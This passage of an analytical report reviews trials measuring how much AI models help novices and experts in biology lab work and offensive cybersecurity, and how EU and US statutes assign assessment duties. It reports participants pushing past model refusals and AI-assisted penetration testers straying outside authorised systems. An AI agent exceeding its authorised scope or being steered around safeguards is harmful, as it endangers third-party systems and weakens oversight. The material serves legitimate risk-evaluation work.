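The bottom row shows the outcome the researchers had committed to in advance. Five people completed the core workflow with the internet alone, and four completed it with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

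The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture. The 13.5-point difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than it looks because people who keep attending are no longer a random sample, and the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

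Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also averages across tasks, so the estimate may partly reflect help where it matters least. If molecular cloning is the bottleneck, for example, better cell culture adds little to the chance of completing the whole workflow.

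Participants with models also got further through the tasks, doing better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A second analysis allowed for this by counting only the furthest step each person reached. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models help people progress. Models probably help people modestly in starting tasks and progressing through them, but whether they help people finish remains unproven.

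The trial also gives a real example of the error in multiplying average success rates. Multiplying the averages for the three core tasks gives about 1.2% with the internet and 2.0% with models, which looks like a sizeable uplift. The observed rates of success on all three tasks were 6.6% with the internet and 5.2% with models, so the apparent uplift disappears. Both observed rates are much higher than the products because success on the tasks wasn't independent.

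### How large an effect the trial could detect

Active Site had expected many more people to finish. It planned for about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were 12% with the internet and 27% with models, also well above the actual rates.

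Low success rates reduce a trial's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.645 × √[2p(1 − p)] + 0.84 × √[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)])² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the success rate without AI, b is the rate with it, and p is the average of the two. The 1.645 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when testing only for improvement, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a at 6.6%:

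| True success rate with models | Increase | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | about 1,300 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 250 |
| 20% | 3 times | about 78 |

With groups of 76 and 77 people, the trial could therefore reliably detect only a tripling, to about 20%. The exact test the researchers used is somewhat stricter and raises the figure to about 22%. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

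The result counts strongly against the effect the planners had in mind. If models had raised the completion rate to 40%, about 31 people in the group with access to models would have finished instead of four. But the result doesn't show that models were useless to novices in 2025. A future trial could gain statistical power by giving people more time, so that more of them finish, or by recruiting people with some experience. Detecting a 1.4-fold effect just by enlarging the trial would take about 2,600 people.

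### Wrong advice and missing skill

Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on know-how no chatbot can supply. In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested this explanation against participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on molecular cloning. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

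The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as requesting the correct pieces. Many of them, however, had asked for several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, the reanalysis found this sequence:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| In the group with models | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
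| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on part on the original count, and 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the group, well above the 18% in the comparison group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who choose correctly may also be better at hands-on work, but it suggests that bad advice prevented many people in the group from succeeding.

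The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but better answers in a replayed conversation don't necessarily mean that participants would finish more samples.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn routine skills such as pipetting in days or weeks, while expert judgement about unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports this. Its designers had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half the comparison group managed it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the low success rates on the other core tasks suggest that eight weeks isn't enough for most beginners to combine such skills.

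### Written biology tasks

Models helped novices much more on biology tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested people on eight sets of problems. Novices with models outperformed those with only the internet on seven of the eight.

The study combined two designs. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, worked on long coding problems. Most did only one problem, either with or without a model. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

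Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Scores on individual tests varied widely:

| Test | Novices with models | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Internet only 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Internet only 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% on average |
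| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |

The novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. Still, it shows that novices can now produce written answers that used to require years of training.

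On most tests, though, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored about half as much as the models alone (25.3 versus 49.2). People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that many novices overruled correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models outscored even the best model alone, although a few had found some of the questions posted online.

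The uplift is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but its exact size is uncertain. Only ten people answered the written questions, some participants had tested models before, and the ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. On the one set of problems where models didn't help, participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, which may have given them much of the help the models would have provided. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also make that result harder to interpret.

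Refusals seem to have mattered little elsewhere, since about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Answers written with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. A human grader could easily learn to recognise such answers, which matters for trials in which people grade written plans.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

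The choice of models can't explain the gap, because both studies offered largely the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Part of the gap arises because the laboratory figure of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, while 4.16 is a ratio of odds. For a task that 20% of people complete without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises the success rate to 51%. That is about a 2.5-fold increase, just inside the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For a task with a 5% success rate, the same odds ratio gives a 3.6-fold increase, well outside the interval. The two results are therefore closer than the figures 1.4 and 4.16 suggest, though they probably still differ.

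The rest of the gap probably comes partly from the steps that question sets leave out, such as describing a problem and carrying out the advice. Experts write the test questions and supply the relevant facts, whereas 40% of the people who had models in the laboratory never uploaded an image. Errors also matter more in the laboratory, because choosing the wrong DNA can ruin weeks of later work, while a wrong test answer loses only one mark.

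Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at cell culture in the Active Site trial. AISI, by contrast, reports that in its unpublished studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether heavier use causes success, since keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder. Without success rates for a comparison group, the amount of uplift in the AISI studies is still unknown.

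AISI reported that non-experts who used models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which is nearly right only if success is rare. With an odds ratio of 4.7, a 5% success rate using the internet alone would correspond to about 20% with models, a fourfold increase, while a 40% rate would correspond to about 76%, less than double.

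### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic uses smaller trials in its decisions about releasing models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it reviewed.

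Groups this small can still be informative because a graded plan carries more information than a pass or fail, but they miss moderate effects. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a trial with nine people per group has a margin of error of about 20 points on the difference between the groups' average scores. The uplift that Anthropic found, which Zhang and colleagues describe as notable, contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

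The spring 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two trials with more skilled people. In one, PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise wrote a virology protocol. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet averaged 37%. The ratio is 1.7, and the highest possible was 2.7 given the internet-only group's score. Anthropic had earlier reported a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. A more capable model can therefore have a lower ratio, particularly if the comparison group scores higher.

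Counting serious mistakes avoids that ceiling. A summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives these averages:

| Model used by the biologists | Critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced. The difference may be real, but a gap of one failure could equally be noise in a small trial. If it is noise, the improvement of 1.3 failures from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview isn't decisive either. None of the biologists produced a complete protocol without critical failures.

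In the second trial, biologists planned a catastrophic scenario from start to finish. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same summary, reports that expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. Results like these show that Mythos Preview improved trained people's plans without making them good enough. They provide little evidence about execution, because the biologists only wrote plans.

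In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

### Why newer models lack a laboratory trial

No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's September assessment, recommends that the company run more tests with people and bring in independent assessors. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra adds a test of simulated laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the test's purpose as measuring how much of a workflow the model can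 carry out on its own. The test therefore measures what an agent can do, not what a person could do with the model's help.

Timing is a large part of the problem. In an article for METR, one of the organisers of the Active Site trial points out that four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. The organiser argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the written benchmark LAB-Bench.

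It proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick written tests for each model in between. The trials would show how well the written tests predict what people can do. This plan, like retesting agents, makes sense only for models that a company runs on its own servers. For a model that anyone can download, the trial has to come before release.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Some critics think that trials with novices test the wrong people. People with training can make better use of a model, so a model that is improving at biology should help experts before it helps beginners. If companies wait until novices succeed in a laboratory, they will learn of the risk late. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001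 came from a researcher at a US Army laboratory.

Recent misuse reports also suggest that scientists are a greater danger than beginners. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from September 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. But scientists probably ask most of the advanced biology questions that Claude receives, so they would make up most of such a list even if beginners were the greater danger.

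The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. That is 0.2 people among 200,000 biology PhDs and 300 among 300 million Americans. Novices would then be the larger danger unless an expert was at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Righetti estimates that, without AI, trained PhDs are only 200 times as likely as the general public to succeed in the laboratory, though he counts only people with enough money to try.

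This reply works best for known weapons. Many trained biologists may already be able to make one, so AI adds more danger by helping the much larger number of people who can't. The reply works poorly for novel weapons, which beginners are unlikely to design however many of them try. For both kinds of weapon, a company that wants early warning should test the people closest to succeeding. For known weapons, those are probably science graduates with some laboratory experience.

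The Active Site trial excluded most trained biologists. Its researchers checked whether prior biology experience changed the effect of models on participants' cell culture work, and found no evidence that it did. But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial had few experienced people to compare. There seems to be no large public laboratory trial of trained biologists using AI.

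Experts differ from each other more than beginners do, which makes separate groups of them harder to compare. One may have three years of lab experience and another twenty. A *crossover trial* reduces this problem by having each person do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, a crossover trial needs (1 − r) ÷ 2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, that is one fifth, so a crossover trial with 30 experts could replace a separate-group trial with 150.

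The advantage of testing the same biologists with and without the model depends on finding two tasks that are equally hard but don't teach the same skill. A biologist who learns a technique from the model in the first task will still know it when working without the model in the second. This raises scores in the comparison condition and makes the uplift look smaller. For novel weapons, the researchers would also have to decide what counts as success on a problem that nobody has solved, and find a harmless substitute for it.

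## The same cyber challenges given to people, assisted people and agents

People, assisted people and agents are easier to compare in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can all attempt the same task on the same computers. Researchers mostly use *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system or solves a security puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. A contestant either finds the flag or doesn't, so nobody has to grade a written plan.

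### RAND's trial with people

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people. Half had no AI, and the other half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

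The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of RAND's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and RAND treats the larger gain for novices as limited evidence.

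If there were 39 novices in each group, the margin of error on an 18-point gain would be about 20 points, so the true gain could be zero. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, because both gains are uncertain.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later questions. Help of this kind can lead more people to begin an attack, but an attack does no damage if it stalls partway through.

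Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. AI may also have changed who finished. If it helped some slow novices finish, for example, the true speedup for novices would be larger than 2.2 times.

Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages to get an answer. The trial therefore probably understates what people could have done with models that always complied. But refusals are unlikely to explain the failures on the harder chains, because half of the AI group met none and almost nobody finished them.

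### The same challenges given to an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and total fees were less than $20. The people in the trial had eight hours each, or up to about 1,250 hours between them.

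The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung, so they were very nearly testing a scaffolded system without a person.

The result has some weaknesses. One model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the same target. Resetting the target between runs would prevent this. The systems were also known to be vulnerable and had no defenders. RAND concludes that such challenges may be close to saturation.

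The title's claim about novices is an inference, since no novices took part in the retest. RAND argues that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is the delegation argument, and most of its premises hold here. The models were public, they complied, and simple prompts were enough. A novice might still miss a hung process or interrupt an agent that was doing well.

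A small trial could settle the matter. If 20 novices each had an hour or two with Claude Code and all of them succeeded, the true success rate would very probably be above 86%. The nearest published evidence is much more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience as she used an agent framework, and compared her results with survey answers from 29 other people.

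### Three changes at once

RAND's second study used newer models than its first, replaced the chat window with a coding agent, and had almost no human involvement. Any of these differences could explain the change from near-total failure to complete success. Testing the combinations separately would show which mattered.

| Models and scaffold | Novice taking part | No person |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models in a chat window | RAND's trial | Not possible |
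| 2026 models in a chat window | | Not possible |
| 2025 models in a coding agent | | |
| 2026 models in a coding agent | | RAND's retest |

Two combinations are impossible because a model in a plain chat window needs somebody to carry out its suggestions. That leaves four untested.

The cheapest gap to fill is a test of the 2025 models in a coding agent with no person involved. It would probably cost tens of dollars, provided the developers still offer those models. If the agent solved the harder chains, the 2025 models were already capable enough, and the novices failed because of the chat window or how they used it. If the agent failed, the newer models were necessary.

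The other three need human participants. Researchers could randomly assign novices to all four combinations in the middle column, repeating RAND's original condition so that every group comes from the same pool. About 20 people per group would be enough to tell whether nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, but not to detect a modest gain.

Changing only one thing at a time could be misleading. A better scaffold may help a strong model much more than a weak one, and then there would be no single answer to how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

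### A competition with the same models on both sides

A university competition gave people and agents the same models, which removed one of RAND's three changes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 24-hour event, which the researchers ran with 17 new challenges so that nobody could look up the solutions. Of the 95 people who competed, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant with three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran each model in four agent frameworks, for 12 configurations in all.

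The best agent, a company's proprietary system running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in fees, though the paper also gives the figure as $95.32. The average configuration solved about 33% of the challenges, compared with about 25% for the average human team.

The agents had some advantages. They could make up to three attempts at each challenge, usually with a larger budget each time. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and reported the best. An attacker could do the same, so the scores are reasonable estimates of what the systems can achieve. A single attempt with an ordinary prompt would probably score lower.

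#### How prompting limited people

Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 messages from 38 participants. Before the event, most people expected to work with the AI by trial and error. During it, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

People with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with little experience. They used recognised prompting techniques far more often, and they supplied details the model had no access to, such as an error message or an odd delay in a server's reply. Some of the lowest-scoring teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer.

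People who were new to AI accounted for 91% of the safeguards' refusals, often because they worded a legitimate request badly. A trial that recruits such people may therefore record more refusals than experienced users would get.

The researchers conclude that participants' prompting limited their results more than the models' reasoning did. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign prompting skill, and they measured experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. People who reported more may have been better at security in general. The chat window was also a handicap, because participants were in effect doing by hand what an agent does automatically. They typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's commands.

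After the event, participants expected less of AI than before, and many complained of flawed reasoning and invented facts. Yet the same models, run as agents, beat nearly all the participants. An assessor who relied on users' impressions would have underestimated what the models could do.

#### What changed with the model and the framework

The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

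| Framework | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two stronger frameworks let the model install whatever tools it needed and use the command line directly. The other two were built for this kind of challenge, but they restricted the model to a fixed set of tools or to unfamiliar versions of common commands.

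The weakest combination, Haiku 3.5 in the Cybench agent, solved one challenge. Switching only the model, to Sonnet 4.5, raises the total to three, as does switching only the agent, to the proprietary one. Making both changes raises it to 12. An assessor who tested each change separately and added the gains would have expected about five.

The model and the framework mattered about equally in the set tested by Tang and colleagues. Success ranged from 15% with the weakest model to 49% with the strongest, averaged over the frameworks, and from 12% with the weakest framework to 49% with the strongest, averaged over the models. These figures don't clearly support their claim that the model is the dominant bottleneck. The improvement between RAND's studies may likewise have needed both a better model and a better framework.

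#### Adding a person to the agent

The proprietary agent's developers later gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, which would have won the competition. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to read the program's code instead, and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked.

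This illustrates how little help an agent may need. It is weaker evidence of how much the help improves performance, because the agent also got another attempt and its developers already knew where it had failed. Giving the agent another attempt without help would have separated the effect of the help from that of the extra attempt.

### Teams that chose to use AI

The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells cybersecurity training. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, covers a three-day competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. Of the 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%).

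Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges, compared with 16% for those without. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) attributes the same figures to "top" teams, so it is worth checking which teams a quoted figure covers.

Teams decided for themselves whether to use AI, although Hack The Box describes the comparison as controlled. A team that sets up an agent for a competition is probably more skilled or more committed than one that signs up out of curiosity. This can produce a large difference in solve rates even if AI has no effect. Suppose skilled teams solve 30% of challenges and casual teams 5%, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the AI-assisted teams are skilled but only 20% of the others are, the AI-assisted teams will average 20% and the others 10%, so AI will appear to double the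 solve rate.

A later Hack The Box event suggests that this is a real concern. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, compared with 16 of the next 75. The rankings can't show whether strong teams were more willing to adopt AI or became strong by using it.

Comparing only the best teams doesn't solve the problem. Averaged across challenges, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5%. The drop might mean that AI helps experts less, or that the two groups differ less in skill near the top. The ratio also has less room to rise when the human-only teams already solve many challenges. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, its top AI-assisted group had six teams.

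The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, so an excellent team could still win without AI in 2025. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so the best of them would probably beat the best AI-assisted team even if the two groups were equally good on average.

People oversaw the agents in the AI-assisted teams, so the figures describe human-model teams. No group of agents worked alone, and the results don't show how much the people contributed. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) organised a different competition, and in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* they point out that flags alone can't separate the model's ability from human steering. They required entrants to submit conversation logs or records of the agent's actions, and gave no credit for a flag that the record didn't explain. Hack The Box could learn much more from its next event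 by doing the same, or by offering agents to a random selection of the teams that want them.

The company also has an interest in the outcome. It recommends that employers train staff to direct AI agents, and it could sell that training. This is a reason to give more weight to the counts than to the conclusions about hiring.

### A penetration test under all three conditions

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people alone, people with an agent, and the agent alone on a *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They recruited 40 people with practical experience, matched them in pairs by skill, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones.

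People alone averaged 26.75 points and people with the agent averaged 65.95. The assisted person did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the agent almost certainly helped. It didn't help everyone equally, though, and the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

The agent alone scored 76, and the average assisted person scored 65.95. The synergy ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is 65.95 ÷ 76, or about 0.87, so by this measure adding a person made the result worse.

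The ranking changes if success means getting from the exposed outer part of the network into the internal part. Three of the 20 people without AI did this, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. The agent alone never got in. It found 22 weaknesses in the outer network but kept working on one application that led no further. One participant whose agent was stuck on the same application told it to try another, and it got in. Another participant accepted the agent's assessment that no options were left, and stopped.

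For an attacker who wants a company's files, reaching the internal network is probably the better measure, so the study is a counterexample to the idea that people only hinder an agent. But the researchers ran the agent alone just once. Even if it could get inside 65% of the time, as the assisted people did, a single run would fail 35% of the time. Five runs would all fail only about 0.5% of the time, so a few more runs would have made the comparison much stronger.

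Human direction may also add less as models improve. The researchers chose their model partly because it rarely refused authorised work, and it was not the strongest available. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that the two Astra models got through Zero Energy without human direction.

Having a person involved didn't keep the agent under control. Fifteen of the 20 AI-assisted participants tested systems outside the authorised area, compared with two of the 20 without AI. Testing those systems could get a professional tester into serious trouble but would hardly matter to a criminal.

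### What an assessor would have concluded

Empty cells in this table mark conditions that the researchers didn't test or report separately.

| Study and measure | People alone | People with a chatbot | People with an agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: novices, easiest chain | Baseline | 18 points above baseline | | Solved |
| RAND: technical participants, easiest chain | Baseline | 5 points above baseline | | Solved |
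| RAND: harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Almost nobody finished | | Solved |
| University: challenges solved | | About 25% on average (includes teams outside the study) | 14 of 17, with the developers' help | 12 of 17 at best, 33% on average |
| Hack The Box: solved at least one | 46% | | 73% | |
| Penetration test: average score | 26.75 | | 65.95 | 76 (one run) |
| Penetration test: reached internal network | 15% | | 65% | No (one run) |

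In all three RAND rows, the last column supports the opposite verdict to the other columns, at least for anyone able to set up the agent. Without it, the first two rows would suggest that AI might help novices with a simple attack and makes little difference to technical people, and the third that harder attacks were beyond both groups. An assessor applying a threshold about novices would then reasonably have judged that the models of 2025 did not cross it. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but its retest reflects what AI could do in April. The trial was sound evidence about people using 2025 chatbots, but it was already out of date as a guide to what novices could do.

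Neither RAND result shows whether a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which includes automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. The challenge systems were easier to attack than such targets, so an agent's success on them would justify a harder test but not a High rating.

The human results in the university row suggest a useful but unreliable assistant. Of the participants with little experience of either AI or hacking, 85% solved one challenge or none. The agent's result suggests a system that could compete with the best students at the event. Both results come from the same models in the same 24 hours, so newer models can't explain the difference here.

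An assessor could conclude from the Hack The Box row that AI-assisted teams did better, but not how much of the difference AI caused, because self-selection could account for a large part of it. The assessor therefore shouldn't use these figures to decide whether a model crosses an uplift threshold.

The two penetration-test rows would lead to different decisions about what to test next. An assessor might drop the human participants to save money when judging by average score, but would keep them when judging by access to the internal network, because the agent's failure alone would give false reassurance.

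For an attack that takes place entirely on a computer, it therefore makes sense to test the agent first. RAND's retest cost less than $20, so an assessor can afford to repeat such a test many times and with every new model. If the agent completes the attack, a small trial can check whether novices can set up the agent and leave it to work. If the agent keeps failing, the next step is to give it to skilled people, since it may need only a few words of direction.

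## What AI statutes attach duties to

Three statutes require developers of the most capable AI models to assess and report on severe risks: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. All three identify those models mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Training compute is a property of the bare model, and adding a scaffold or a skilled user doesn't change it. A firm that makes a model far more capable by building software around it may therefore have no duty to assess the result.

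### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI *models* and for AI *systems*. In both cases, most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops or commissions the model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Because this is hard to check directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as an indicator, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, but a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

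The duty to assess severe risks applies only to models with *systemic risk*, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models'. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which often means before training ends. The provider can contest the classification with evidence of weak capabilities, such as benchmark results, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Most of the company thresholds also separate what a model can do from how safely the company offers it.

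The compute count includes work that improves the model before release, such as generating private training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes the compute an agent uses on a task, although the same agent can often complete much longer tasks with a larger token budget.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated. This is one of the few ways a scaffold could affect a model's legal status, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

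For systems, the main test is intended use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that this test is awkward for agents, which people can use for almost anything. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

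An agent is a system and usually contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and the rules for general-purpose models can both apply to it. These rules start at different times, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, postponed those for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
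| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Fines for model providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

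### What the Code of Practice asks developers to test

Providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that it is relevant to providers of models and "not AI systems". But providers who follow it are also expected to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when people use it. The duty therefore falls on model providers, but what they assess is closer to a scaffolded system.

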